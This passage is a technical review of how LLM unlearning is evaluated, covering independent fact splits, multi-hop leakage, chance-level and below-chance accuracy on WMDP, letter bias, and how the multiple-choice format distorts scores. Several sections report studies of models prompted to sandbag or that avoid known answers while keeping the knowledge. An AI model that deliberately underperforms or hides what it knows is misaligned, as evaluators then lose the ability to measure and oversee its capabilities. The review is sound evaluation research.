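where $\theta$ stands for the weights before unlearning, $U$ for the unlearning process and $Y$ for the answer. $I$ is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces our uncertainty about another.

Nobody can compute this directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it by having the developer unlearn all the facts and then divide them at random into an accessible part and a held-out part. An evaluator may use the accessible facts to try to recover the held-out ones from the model. This works only if the facts are independent, meaning that someone who knew all but one of them, and everything else in the training data, still could not guess the last. If the facts are independent, any held-out fact the evaluator recovers must still have been in the weights after unlearning.

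They built four datasets on this principle. The first contains twentieth-century events and their years, the second is MMLU split so that no subject appears in both parts, and the third is the filtered version of WMDP. The fourth pairs random names with random birth years, which they first had to teach to the model. In 2024, working mainly with Llama 3 8B, they recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy on held-out facts for every method they tried, including RMU. They also recovered most of the lost accuracy from the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had released.

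The 88% figure is a ratio of raw accuracies, uncorrected for guessing. If the original accuracy were 60%, for example, a model that had lost every fact would still "recover" 42% of that accuracy by guessing. A recovery of 88% would mean an accuracy of about 53%, which would preserve four fifths of the original lead over chance. That is still far from removal, but the figure applies only to methods from 2024.

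This test depends on the facts being independent of one another. Deeb and Roger checked this for the birthdays by giving the accessible ones to a model that had never seen any of the birthdays. Its best accuracy on the held-out ones was 31.2%. Each held-out part had 157 questions, so that score is within the range expected from guessing. They had no such check for the filtered WMDP questions, because Llama 3 had presumably read much of the relevant material. For those, they instead measured how similar the questions were and read the closest pairs that remained after filtering.

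Work by Feng and colleagues suggests that training and test questions can look independent when they aren't. They wrote 2,000 four-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors, ten for each, and trained Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Phi-1.5, a small model, came out before TOFU, so it couldn't have known anything about these people, but training on some of the questions significantly raised its accuracy on others. Feng and colleagues describe the questions as being about distinct people and conclude that TOFU contains spurious correlations, which are regularities that help a model answer without the knowledge being tested.

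The rise may have more than one cause. With ten questions per author, splitting by question instead of by author could put facts about one person on both sides of the split. A small model may also get better at answering with a letter, which could explain a rise towards the chance level of 25% but not beyond it. To score above chance on invented authors it has not seen, the model needs some clue, perhaps in the wording of the questions or in patterns in how the program generated the authors. Whatever the cause, an evaluator who saw such a rise in an unlearned model might take it for the return of hidden knowledge.

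This doesn't overturn the 2024 result. The birthdays passed the check that TOFU's questions failed, and the MMLU split keeps whole subjects separate. Some leakage is possible on the filtered WMDP questions, which would make the recovery look larger than it was.

The best safeguard is to give the same accessible facts to a model that never learned the rest. *SHRED* makes this comparison on TOFU, using a model retrained without the forget set. Brief training on 40 of that set's 400 question-answer pairs raised the average probability that the retrained model gave to the correct answers by 0.05. The rise was 0.67 after unlearning with RMU, 0.47 with NPO and 0.15 with *SHRED*'s own method. So leakage explains only a small part of what came back after RMU or NPO, at least for these open questions. For WMDP, the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could be used for the same comparison on the biology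 questions.

A reader of *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, an essay that accompanied Deeb and Roger's paper, raised a subtler objection. Even if a perfect method cut everything about Harry Potter out of a model, it might leave a hole of exactly the right shape for a little Harry Potter text to bring back the held-out facts. Under Deeb and Roger's definition, that method would not have removed all the information, because a hole whose shape reveals the missing facts still carries information about them. The essay's author replied, more practically, that someone who wanted to misuse the model could exploit the hole too.

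Independent splits also cover less than WMDP. Deeb and Roger left out questions that test skills, because a skill such as programming can't be divided into facts that give no help in guessing one another. The essay, however, argues that most skills depend on knowledge, such as the syntax of a programming language, that one could remove in the same way. But nobody has yet shown how to build a fair split for a skill, and skills make up much of what the cyber questions test.

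### Reaching a forgotten fact indirectly

An independent split deliberately removes the connections between facts. In ordinary use, a model combines facts, and one that it no longer states may still contribute to an answer. The benchmark *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) tests this with multi-hop questions, which take more than one step of reasoning. For instance, a model that has unlearned a man's citizenship must say which continent his country is on, and the question doesn't name the country.

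Earlier benchmarks mostly used chains of this type. Qian and colleagues add five other structures. Answering a question may require applying a general rule to a case, recognizing somebody by another name, combining several conditions, eliminating alternatives, or reasoning backwards from a consequence that turned out to be false. They used GPT-4o to write the questions from Wikidata facts and the Harry Potter books, and other language models to reject questions that skipped a step or had more than one answer.

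Their score is the share of the base model's accuracy that unlearning removes:

$$FQ = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy after unlearning}}{\text{accuracy before unlearning}}$$

The table gives this as a percentage for NPO and RMU on the direct question and three of the six structures. A higher number means more forgetting.

| Model and method | Direct | Chain | Elimination | Backwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
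| Llama-3.1-8B, NPO | 71.9 | 60.6 | 31.4 | 26.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RMU | 22.0 | 33.0 | 81.3 | 10.6 |
| Qwen3-14B, NPO | 28.4 | 25.3 | 4.7 | 51.9 |
| Qwen3-14B, RMU | 17.7 | 21.5 | 14.3 | 31.1 |
| Qwen3-32B, NPO | 58.9 | 65.9 | 15.9 | 41.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, RMU | 50.7 | 49.4 | 29.5 | 33.6 |

For NPO on Llama, accuracy falls by nearly three quarters on direct questions and by about a quarter on backward questions. A developer who tested only direct questions and chains would have overestimated the forgetting. But the differences don't follow a simple rule. NPO leaves accuracy on elimination questions largely intact on all three models, whereas RMU on Llama lowers it more than for any other question type in the table.

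Some of this variation probably has little to do with knowledge. The score doesn't correct for guessing, and elimination questions may be easier to guess because they have to narrow down the alternatives. A correct answer about a continent also doesn't prove that the model knows the country, since the model might have guessed from a French-sounding name. One method, which weakens the model's attention to important words in the forget set, raised Llama's accuracy on rule-and-case questions by more than half. Unlearning is very unlikely to have taught the model these facts, so its answers must also depend on something other than knowledge.

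Failure on these questions is just as hard to interpret, because a model that can no longer put two facts together will fail multi-hop questions even if it still has both. On Llama, a method called PALU removed 93% of the accuracy on the Wikidata questions, but it also halved the model's score on a general test of reasoning.

Qian and colleagues tested general facts and fiction, so these percentages can't be applied to hazardous knowledge. Indirect questions matter more there, though, because an attacker would rarely need a fact in the form WMDP asks for. A comparable test in biology or cybersecurity would need questions whose individual steps are safe to publish, even if the conclusion is not. It would also need a model that never learned the forgotten facts, to measure how often the clues alone lead to the right answer.

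## What accuracy at or below chance shows

Without a model that never learned the facts in WMDP, researchers usually compare an unlearned model's score with the chance level of 25%. *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024) states the assumption: a model that has forgotten the subject should guess, so accuracy close to 25% indicates success. In *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026), by contrast, lower accuracy means stronger unlearning, with no lower limit. A fall from 64% to 30% counts as progress under both rules, but a model that falls to 15% has overshot the first rule's target by ten points, while under the second it has unlearned more than a model that guesses at random.

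### From accuracy to known questions

The simplest way to interpret an accuracy $a$ is to assume that the model knows the answers to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses on the rest, where it is right a quarter of the time:

$$a = k + \frac{1-k}{4}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = \frac{a - 0.25}{0.75}$$

A model is guessing in this sense if it is right on a quarter of the questions it lacks the knowledge to answer, even if its choices aren't random.

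*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) tested versions of Zephyr-7B on WMDP's 1,273 biology questions. Besides RMU and NPO, it included a model trained with DPO (Direct Preference Optimization), which teaches a model to prefer one reply over another, in this case a refusal over the correct answer. The last two columns of the table can be calculated from the accuracies.

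| Zephyr-7B | Accuracy on WMDP biology | Questions known ($k$) | Standard errors above 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.4% | 53% | 32 |
| After RMU | 29.9% | 7% | 4.0 |
| After NPO | 29.5% | 6% | 3.7 |
| After refusal training with DPO | 27.9% | 4% | 2.4 |

By this estimate, the base model could answer about 669 questions without guessing and the RMU model about 83, a drop of 88%. This is also the share of the base model's above-chance accuracy that RMU removed, which is $f$ in the proposed test of the withheld questions.

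A model that guessed on all $n$ questions wouldn't score exactly 25%. Its accuracy would have a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{n}}$$

which is about 1.2 points for 1,273 questions. The RMU model's 29.9% is four standard errors above chance, and pure guessing would produce a score that high about three times in 100,000. Łucki and colleagues nevertheless write that methods like RMU can reduce accuracy "to random chance". That is reasonable if it means only that the remaining lead is small. But the model answered about 62 more questions correctly than one would expect from guessing, so its choices still had something to do with the right answers.

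The refusal-trained model has the lowest $k$ in the table, although it was trained only to prefer refusals. Łucki and colleagues also applied the model's final output step to the activations of its earlier layers, to get an answer letter from each layer. At the best layer, the refusal-trained model's accuracy was 48.2%, which corresponds to a $k$ of 31%. Picking the best layer inflates accuracy slightly, but the same procedure raised the RMU model's accuracy by only two points. So $k$ at most estimates the knowledge that reaches the final choice of letter, and a model may have much more.

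The formula also assumes that a model either knows an answer or has no idea. A model that knows none of the answers but can rule out one wrong option on every question will score 33% by guessing among the other three, which the formula wrongly converts to knowing 11% of the answers. The RMU model's 29.9% could mean that it knows the answers to 7% of the questions, or that it can rule out one option on 59% of them. Unlearning would have left some facts intact in the first case, but only a vague familiarity with most of the subject in the second.

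Partial knowledge seems to be common. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tested gemma-2b-it, a small Google model, which answered 560 of the biology questions correctly, or 44%. According to the formula, it knew about 322 of them. But when they put the four options in all 24 possible orders, it chose the right one every time on only 172 questions. This standard is strict, since a model could know an answer and still miss it in one order. Even so, the formula's estimate is nearly twice the number of questions the model could answer reliably.

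### Why the target may lie above 25%

Some WMDP questions test harmless knowledge. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, Easley and Farquhar (2025) rated 128 sampled cyber questions by hand and judged that 20 didn't test dangerous knowledge. One asks which command changes a file's permissions, and another how to compress files. An ideal unlearning method would leave the model able to answer such questions.

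Their base model, Gemma 2 9B, scored 58% on the cyber questions as a whole. If it keeps that accuracy on the 20 harmless questions and guesses on the other 108, it will score

$$\frac{0.25 \times 108 + 0.58 \times 20}{128} \approx 0.30$$

Easley and Farquhar call this estimate conservative, because the harmless questions tend to be basic ones that the model probably answers better than the rest. If the model answers all 20 correctly, the floor rises to 37%.

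The sample is small, and other raters might classify the questions differently. Sampling error alone means the true share of harmless questions could be anywhere from about 10% to 23%, which would put the floor between 28% and 33% under the conservative assumption. A high floor also favors the paper's own method, which stops training once accuracy drops below 38%. It ended at 37%, which the paper describes as optimal forgetting. That description is right only if the model answers every harmless question correctly and has no knowledge left about the others. A score of 37% could equally come from a model that forgot some harmless answers and kept some dangerous ones. Reporting accuracy separately for the two kinds of question would have shown which was the case.

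The choice of target accuracy affects which method looks best. In the same experiment, RMU lowered accuracy by 24.0 points, to about 34%, while Easley and Farquhar's method lowered it by 21.2 points. RMU is better if lower accuracy is always better, but both scores lie between the two estimates of the floor, so which method comes closer to the floor depends on the estimate used.

The floor also depends on how much the base model knew. Zephyr-7B scored 44.0% on the cyber questions before RMU in the 2024 results, so the same calculation gives a floor of 28.0%. After RMU it scored 28.2%, almost exactly the score expected from a model that had lost all the dangerous knowledge and kept the harmless part. CUT had brought the score down to 24.9%, about three points below the corresponding floor. This suggests that CUT also stopped the model from correctly answering questions about file permissions,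 although the score looked like complete success in Li and colleagues' table.

Nobody has published a comparable count for the biology questions. If about one in eight were harmless, and Zephyr-7B answered those as well as it had answered the whole set before unlearning and guessed on the rest, it would score 29.9% without any hazardous knowledge. A score four standard errors above chance shows that the model isn't guessing on every question, but not that it kept anything dangerous.

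The target score also rises, for a different reason, if the goal is to remove the influence of particular texts. *SHRED* found that many of the questions depend on knowledge from outside the forget text, so a model retrained without that text would still score above chance. If the goal is safety, this does not excuse a high score, because a dangerous answer is just as dangerous when it comes from another document.

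A model can also sometimes work out the right answer from the wording of the options, even if it never knew the fact.

### How a score falls below 25%

Scores slightly below chance are usually due to luck. After unlearning with CUT, Zephyr-7B scored 22.9% on MMLU's virology questions, where guessing would average 25%. A test would need about 1,700 questions for that gap to equal two standard errors, and the virology section has far fewer.

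Accuracy well below chance can be a sign of knowledge. Psychologists use this to detect people who fake memory loss. Somebody who doesn't know the answers to a forced-choice test should score at chance, so somebody who scores well below it has probably recognised the right answers and avoided them. If a model knows a share $k$ of the answers, avoids them all and guesses on the rest, its accuracy will be $(1-k)/4$. A version of Zephyr-7B that had forgotten nothing and avoided every biology answer it knew would score about 12%. Under the rule that lower is better, it would rank well ahead of every model in the table above.

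In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) told three small language models to pick the option least likely to be correct on questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options, for which chance is 10%. Qwen-2.5-7B scored as low as 2.4% in economics, and Phi-3.5-mini scored between 3.0% and 8.4% in the four subjects tested. Both models could evidently use what they knew to avoid the right answer. Llama-3-8B never scored below 10%, so its results gave no sign that it could do the same.

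In the main experiment, Cacioli gave the models a vaguer instruction to underperform deliberately, as if they were much weaker. None of them fell below chance in any subject. Qwen and Phi mostly didn't follow the instruction, while Llama did so by favouring the letters E and F regardless of the right answer. So a model can hide its knowledge without scoring below chance, and an evaluator can't take the absence of such scores as evidence of ignorance. But Cacioli changed only the prompt, and unlearning may affect a model's choices in other ways.

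Some unlearning methods could directly teach a model to avoid correct answers. When Łucki and colleagues applied NPO and DPO, they used hazardous questions paired with correct answers and trained the model to make those answers less likely. A model might learn from this to rank the correct option last. The average scores of 29.5% and 27.9% don't suggest that this happened on a large scale, although avoidance on some questions could offset knowledge on others.

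A preference for one letter can also move the score below 25%, or above it, without any knowledge at all. A model that always answers A will be right whenever the answer key has A. More generally, if a model picks letters without regard to the question, its expected accuracy is

$$\sum_{\ell} q_\ell\, s_\ell$$

where $q_\ell$ is how often it picks letter $\ell$ and $s_\ell$ is the share of questions for which that letter is correct. After Farrell and colleagues applied RMU to gemma-2b-it, the model answered A on 62% of the biology questions, compared with 25% before. Suppose that A were correct for only 20% of the questions and the other letters shared the rest equally. This habit alone would give an accuracy of 22.5%, which is two standard errors below chance. If A were correct for 30%, it would give 27.5%. Before anyone reads meaning into a gap of two or three points, they should compare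 the score with this sum and not with 25%.

Refusals can lower the score much further if the evaluator counts them as wrong. Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, let the RMU version of Zephyr-7B write its answer instead of comparing the four logits. It wrote one of the four letters on only 36.9% of the biology questions, and 38.7% of those answers were correct. With everything else counted as wrong, accuracy was

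$$0.369 \times 0.387 \approx 14.3\%$$

This accuracy is almost nine standard errors below chance, but the model wasn't avoiding the right answers. It scored much better than chance on the questions it answered, and scoring it by its logits gave 30.2% accuracy over all the questions.

Adding an option to decline to answer has a similar effect. *Leak@k* (2025) added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", to the biology questions. The original model chose it 12.4% of the time, the RMU model 62.5% and the NPO model 94.2%. The NPO model therefore can't score above about 6% on this version of the test, even if it is right whenever it picks another option.

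Finally, a model may follow a mistaken rule that happens to favour wrong answers. *Second Language Acquisition of Neural Language Models* (2023) describes this in tests of grammar, where a model chooses between two sentences. Models often judge by word order instead of sentence structure, which brings accuracy close to zero on some sets of questions. They score this low without recognising the correct sentence and avoiding it. Similarly, an unlearned model that came to prefer short options would score below chance on a test whose correct options tended to be long. An evaluator can't safely apply psychologists' reasoning about faked memory loss to a model without first ruling out this explanation.

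### Telling the explanations apart

The easiest check is to count how often the model picks each letter and compare the counts with the base model's. This requires no new questions and would reveal a shift like the one to A in gemma-2b-it. Counting how often the model fails to write a letter would also explain the 14.3% in Jang and colleagues' experiment.

A strong preference for one letter doesn't mean that the model has lost the knowledge. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026) repeated the experiment on 2,000 questions and rotated the options so that each moved to a new letter. Llama-3-8B, again instructed to underperform, chose E on 51.2% of the questions before the rotation and 49.9% after it. With the options rotated, it was right 72.1% of the time when the correct answer was at E and 4.3% when it was at A. A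 sentence in the prompt had lowered its overall accuracy from 38.0% to 21.7% without removing anything from its weights.

The preference for E was less consistent on individual questions. Llama chose the same letter after the rotation on 37.3% of them, below the 50% that Cacioli had set in advance as proof that it was following position. It chose the same option, at its new letter, on 19.7%. The content therefore still had some influence, though it hardly affected how often the model chose each letter overall.

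An evaluator can ask each question on a four-choice test 24 times, once for each order of the options, as Farrell and colleagues did. Each kind of behaviour leads to a different number of right answers out of 24.

| Behaviour on one question | Right answers in 24 orders |
|---|---|
| Knows the answer | 24 |
| Rules out one wrong option and guesses afresh each time | about 8 |
| Guesses afresh each time | about 6 |
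| Always picks the same letter | exactly 6 |
| Avoids the right option, or firmly believes a wrong one | 0 |

A model that always picks the same letter and a model that guesses both get about six answers right, but how often each letter is chosen can distinguish them. The number of right answers doesn't show whether a model is avoiding the right answer or firmly believes a wrong one. Farrell and colleagues point out that unlearning might destroy a fact and leave the model guessing, or replace it with a wrong one that the model gives consistently. They don't know which is easier to achieve or more desirable.

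Real models don't always fit one row. Farrell and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into more interpretable features, and forced one feature related to evolution to a negative value whenever it became active. On a question about bacteria in bats, gemma-2b-it originally gave the correct answer, A, with a probability above 99%. Setting the feature to around -20 changed its answer to C, also with a probability above 99%. The altered model was right in only 5 of the 24 orders of the answer choices, which is close to the rate expected from guessing, even though it was nearly certain of a wrong answer in the original order. The knowledge was still there, because the weights hadn't changed.

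### Scoring rules that peak at chance

If both high and very low accuracy can be signs of knowledge, it seems sensible to give the best mark to a score of 25% and lower marks on either side. A simple rule of this kind is

$$S(a) = \min\left(\frac{a}{0.25},\; \frac{1-a}{0.75}\right)$$

which is 1 at chance and 0 when the model gets everything right or everything wrong. It gives the RMU version of Zephyr-7B 0.93 for its accuracy of 29.9%. Unlike the rule that lower is better, it doesn't reward a model for avoiding answers it knows.

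As it stands, the rule gives the base model 0.47 before any unlearning has taken place, because only a perfect score on the test earns a zero. It would be better to measure the fall from the base model's own accuracy. The peak should also be at the floor and not automatically at 25%. If an ideal model would score 30% on the cyber questions, a peak at 25% rewards a developer for removing harmless knowledge as well. With base accuracy $b$ and floor $c$, the corrected rule is

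$$S(a) = \min\left(\frac{a}{c},\; \frac{b-a}{b-c}\right)$$

Neither version of the rule shows why a score is low. Under the original rule, Jang and colleagues' RMU model would score 0.57 when it has to write its answers and 0.93 when the software compares its logits, although its weights are the same. The first score is lower because the rule counts missing answer letters as if they were evidence of hidden knowledge. An evaluator has to account for refusals and letter preferences before applying the rule.

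Even then, a perfect mark can hide knowledge. Suppose that a model answers a share $k$ of the questions correctly because it knows them, avoids the right option on a share $v$, and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy is

$$a = k + \frac{1-k-v}{4}$$

which equals 25% whenever $v = 3k$. A model that knows and answers 10% of the questions and avoids the right option on another 30% will score exactly at chance, even though it has information about 40% of the answers. In the grammar tests described in *Second Language Acquisition of Neural Language Models*, some of the narrower sets of questions came out at 0% and others at 100%, which together gave an average near the chance level of 50%.

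Breaking the results down by topic will reveal a mixture of known and avoided answers only if the two fall under different topics. Shuffling the options can't distinguish this mixture from a set of arbitrary beliefs, because both can produce the same counts. A model that knew a quarter of the answers and avoided the rest would be right in all 24 orders of the options on a quarter of the questions and wrong in all 24 on the others. A model that had replaced every lost fact with an arbitrary belief would get about the same result.

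Comparing the right option's logit with those of the wrong options can separate these two cases. If the model has no information about the answers, the right option should have the lowest of the four logits on about a quarter of the questions. If the model avoids right options by pushing their logits down, the right option will have the lowest logit more often. In the example with 10% known and 30% avoided, always choosing the option with the lowest logit would give the right answer on 45% of the questions.

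*Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* includes a test that could detect this pattern. It trains a linear classifier on half of the questions to predict the right answer from the unlearned model's output logits, then tests the classifier on the other half. If unlearning succeeded, the classifier's accuracy should be 25% too. Such a classifier can learn to correct for a constant preference for A, or to choose the option that the model ranks last, so it can find information that the usual accuracy measure misses. But it would miss any knowledge that no longer affects the logits.

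## How the multiple-choice format shapes the score

In a four-choice question, the right answer is among the options and the model only has to pick its letter. This makes the test easy to score, but it can distort an unlearning result in either direction. If the options hint at the right answer, a model scores well on facts it never learned or no longer retains, and unlearning looks less complete than it is. The score can also fall while the model still retains the facts, if unlearning impairs its ability to match an answer to its letter.

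### Options that give the answer away

While preparing to test their filtered models, O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option on WMDP's biology questions gives the right answer 46% of the time. The RMU version of Zephyr-7B scores about 30% on the same questions, so a method that requires no knowledge of biology, or even of English, scores higher than the unlearned model.

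O'Brien and colleagues tested how many WMDP-Bio questions are guessable by giving three language models the four options without the question. Llama 3.3 70B picked the right option 54.7% of the time, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 32B 50.1%. Llama 3.3's result is the most useful because its training data reportedly end in December 2023, before WMDP came out, so it had presumably not seen the answers. All three models were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions (31.8%), compared with about 20 expected from random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues call these 405 shortcut questions and keep the other 868 as a separate test, WMDP-Bio Robust.

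This rule removes a question only if all three models got it right, so some guessable ones remain. The published accuracies imply that Llama 3.3 still got 34% of the 868 remaining questions right without seeing the question text, and the other two models got 29% and 27%.

The table gives accuracy in percent for the unfiltered model and for two models trained on filtered data. The weak filter let some documents back in during the last phase of training.

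| Training data | All 1,273 questions | 405 shortcut questions | 868 robust questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 |
| Strong filter | 39.9 | 49.1 | 34.7 |
| Weak filter | 41.2 | 56.8 | 33.9 |

(The strong filter's scores on the two subsets imply 39.3% overall, so one of its printed figures must be slightly off.)

The filtered models were trained on very little of the relevant biology, yet they scored around 40% on the full test. The baseline for models like these is evidently much closer to 40% than to the 25% expected from random guessing.

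The shortcut questions still measure some biology knowledge. Filtering lowered accuracy on them by 17 to 24 points, about twice as much as on the robust questions. If the models had answered from the wording alone, removing biology text would have made little difference. A knowledgeable model can sometimes answer without reading the question because only one option is a true statement about the virus, and the three-model test counts that as a shortcut too. The strong filter removed 50% of the lead over guessing on the shortcut questions and 47% on the robust ones, so its result hardly depends on which set is used. The choice matters more for the weak filter, which removed 34% and 51%.

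Even on the robust questions, both filtered models were about six standard errors above chance. O'Brien and colleagues therefore built another test, WMDP-Bio Verified Cloze, in which the model never sees the options side by side. The software gives it the question alone and computes how probable it finds the text of each option as an answer:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{i}\; \frac{1}{|a_i|}\,\log P(a_i \mid q)$$

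Here $q$ is the question, $a_i$ the text of option $i$ and $|a_i|$ its length. Without the division, short options would have an advantage, because every extra word lowers the total probability. Some questions make no sense in this form, such as those with "Both A and C" among the options. OpenAI's o3 model identified 197 of these, and removing them leaves 1,076 questions.

The unfiltered model scored 36.3% on the cloze questions, and the filtered models fell to chance. The filtered models' remaining lead over chance on the robust questions therefore seems to have come largely from comparing options. The cloze test should have been able to detect partial knowledge, even though the unfiltered model scored only 11 points above chance. If the filtered models had kept half of that lead, as they did on the lettered questions, they would have scored about 31%, which is more than four standard errors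 above chance with 1,076 questions.

Unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain the filtered models' lower scores either. O'Brien and colleagues further trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on 98,764 multiple-choice documents, after removing any that contained words from their list of biological terms. Both models gained about two points on the robust questions, and the gap between them stayed at almost ten points.

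Still, part of a multiple-choice score reflects skill with the format, as comparisons between models that had not undergone unlearning show. Google's Gemma-3 4B beat the unfiltered model by eight points on the full lettered test but only matched it on the cloze questions. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct beat another open model, Tulu-3 8B, by about three points on lettered questions but trailed it by more than three on cloze questions.

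We have much less evidence for the cyber questions. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to unlearn a set of facts, then trained it on other facts of the same kind to see whether the unlearned ones would return. Accuracy rose on 21 questions and did not rise on 7. The correct answer was the longest option for 11 of the 21 (52%) and 1 of the 7 (14%).

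Those percentages represent 11 questions and 1 question. By Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 18% of the time. Sondej and Yang also found the pattern only after asking Claude Opus 4.1 what distinguished the two groups and following up its suggestion. The 46% figure for biology makes a length cue in the cyber questions plausible, but 28 questions are too few to establish one.

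Another published question asks what a software-testing tool's "max_len" setting does. The right answer, that it sets the maximum length of a test input, is the shortest of the four. The options alone wouldn't give this answer away, so the test with the question removed would probably have passed it as robust, even though a model can get it right from the question's wording without knowing the tool.

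Questions that a model can answer by guessing from clues may inflate the recovery in experiments like this one. Unlearning may suppress everything the model does with a topic, including its use of those clues, and later training may get the model to use them again without restoring any facts.

### Scoring lower than a model that never learned

O'Brien and colleagues also tried circuit breaking on the unfiltered model. Like RMU, this method changes the model's activations on forget text, training them to point in a direction unrelated to their original one. The models with circuit breaking scored slightly lower than the filtered models on the robust multiple-choice questions but higher on the cloze questions.

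Judged by the lettered test, a model trained on the hazardous text and then put through circuit breaking had less hazardous knowledge than one trained on almost none of it. A further experiment suggests why. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 1,000 new multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of papers in the WMDP forget set, with instructions to try not to make the right answer the longest. The models answered the questions with and without the abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, the filtered models did well, but the models with circuit breaking still tended to avoid the right answer.

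Ignorance can't explain that failure, because the answer was in the prompt. Developers may want this behavior in a safeguard, but it means that the same model's low score from memory is little evidence of what it remembers. An open-book version of the test is an easy check, because a model that has only lost the facts should still be able to find them in the prompt.

### How a loss on letters can miss the knowledge

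Circuit breaking doesn't need lettered questions in its training data. If a developer does use them as the forget set, the loss may depend on nothing except the probabilities of the letters. A toy model shows the danger. Suppose that the logit for letter $\ell$ is

$$z_\ell = g\, m_\ell + b_\ell$$

where $m_\ell$ measures how well the option at that letter fits what the model knows, $b_\ell$ is a constant preference for the letter, and $g$ is how strongly the knowledge affects the choice. Training can reduce the forget loss by erasing the knowledge behind $m_\ell$, fact by fact. It can also reduce $g$ to zero, which makes the choice of letter independent of the options' content and leaves all the knowledge where it was.

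Every question in the forget set pushes $g$ in the same direction, while only a few questions bear on any one fact, so training may well change $g$ before it changes the model's knowledge of individual facts. A loss that keeps lowering the probability of the correct letter could even make $g$ negative, and knowledge of an answer would then make the model less likely to choose it.

Adding multiple-choice questions on history or law to the retain set prevents the model from ignoring the options everywhere, but the model can still learn to ignore them whenever a question mentions viruses. To prevent that, the retain set would also need harmless multiple-choice questions about viruses.

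### Flattening the options on purpose

A method called DF-MCQ, for distribution flattening with multiple-choice questions, trains on letters by design. Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, developed it to make a model forget particular people. The model first writes 20 passages about the person, and a language model turns them into 300 to 400 multiple-choice questions. Nobody needs to know the right answers, because training pushes the model towards giving every option the same probability:

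$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i} D_{\text{KL}}\big[P_\theta(c \mid X_i)\,\|\,U\big] + \sum_{j} D_{\text{KL}}\big[P_\theta(c \mid X_j)\,\|\,P_{\text{orig}}(c \mid X_j)\big]$$

$P_\theta(c \mid X)$ is the model's distribution over the letters $c$ for question $X$, $U$ is the flat distribution, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far one distribution is from another. The first sum covers questions about the person to forget, and the second keeps the model close to its original answers, $P_{\text{orig}}$, on questions about other people.

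In the toy model, setting $g$ to zero for questions about the person (and the letter preferences equal) brings the first sum to zero without removing any facts. Sun and colleagues nevertheless argue that their method removes knowledge, unlike obfuscation, which hides a fact among false ones but leaves it in place. An open question has far too many possible answers for training to make them all equally likely, but a lettered question has only a handful. The letters' probabilities add up to nearly one, so making them equal flattens the whole output. Sun and colleagues say the easiest way for the model to do this is to remove the knowledge.

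That last step is an assumption, and the toy model is a counterexample to it. Their experiments are better evidence. On 238 new five-option questions about the people it was trained to forget, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy fell from 74.3% to 18.9%, close to the 20% expected from guessing. It also refused 92.7% of open questions about them, typically by saying that it could find no information, although the training questions contained no refusals. If training had changed only which letter the model chose, it would have kept answering the open questions.

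So the effect spread beyond the multiple-choice format. But Sun and colleagues adjusted the learning rate until the model refused to write a passage about the person, so they partly selected for the refusals they report. The model could also have refused while still recognising the name and retaining information about the person.

They therefore also asked yes-or-no questions and told the model that it must answer. Before unlearning, it answered yes to all the true statements, 30% of one set of false statements and 48% of another. Afterwards, it answered yes to 78% of the true statements and to 58% and 66% of the two false sets. It had lost most of its ability to tell true statements from false ones. Some of that ability may remain, but with only 23 true statements, the 12-point gap between the true statements and the second false set could easily be due to chance.

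A yes-or-no test has its own distortions. The comparison method, WHP+, trains the model on passages about other people with the names swapped. The trained model answered yes to every question about the person, so it was right on all the true statements and wrong on all the false ones. An evaluator who asked only about true statements would have concluded it had forgotten nothing.

The clearest sign that DF-MCQ damaged the model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions comes from questions the unlearning should not have affected, such as where a village mentioned in someone's biography is. Accuracy on the multiple-choice versions fell from 76.7% to 63.2%, but the model's written answers matched the reference answers about as well as before (59.6% overlap, then 60.5%). Sun and colleagues acknowledge a slight side effect of training only on multiple-choice questions. If the test had used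 only multiple-choice questions, the 13.5-point drop would have looked like lost knowledge.

All of this evidence concerns facts about people, in models with fewer than ten billion parameters. Hazardous knowledge is less neatly defined, since there is often no name to trigger a response from the model.

### The same facts in another format

Training on ordinary text can produce the opposite problem. Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, trained models to forget facts about famous people and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. Refusal training on question-and-answer pairs lowered it by 58% on similar questions, 34% on fill-in-the-blank questions and only 5% on multiple-choice questions. Gradient ascent on running text lowered it by 49% on fill-in-the-blank questions and 20% on multiple-choice ones.

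Their explanation is that training makes a particular answer, such as the year 1947, less likely, but doesn't change the likelihood of the letter A that stands for 1947 in a test. Sondej and Yang similarly found that a loss pushing down the logit of the answer's own words strongly prevented the model from recalling the answer, but the model could still recognise it among the options.

The percentages exaggerate the contrast somewhat. The probability of a written answer can fall almost to zero, whereas a model guessing between four letters still assigns the right one a probability of 25%. If the original model assigned the right letter 80%, complete forgetting would lower that probability by only 69%. Gradient ascent's 20% fall would then be 29% of the possible fall, still well short of 49%.

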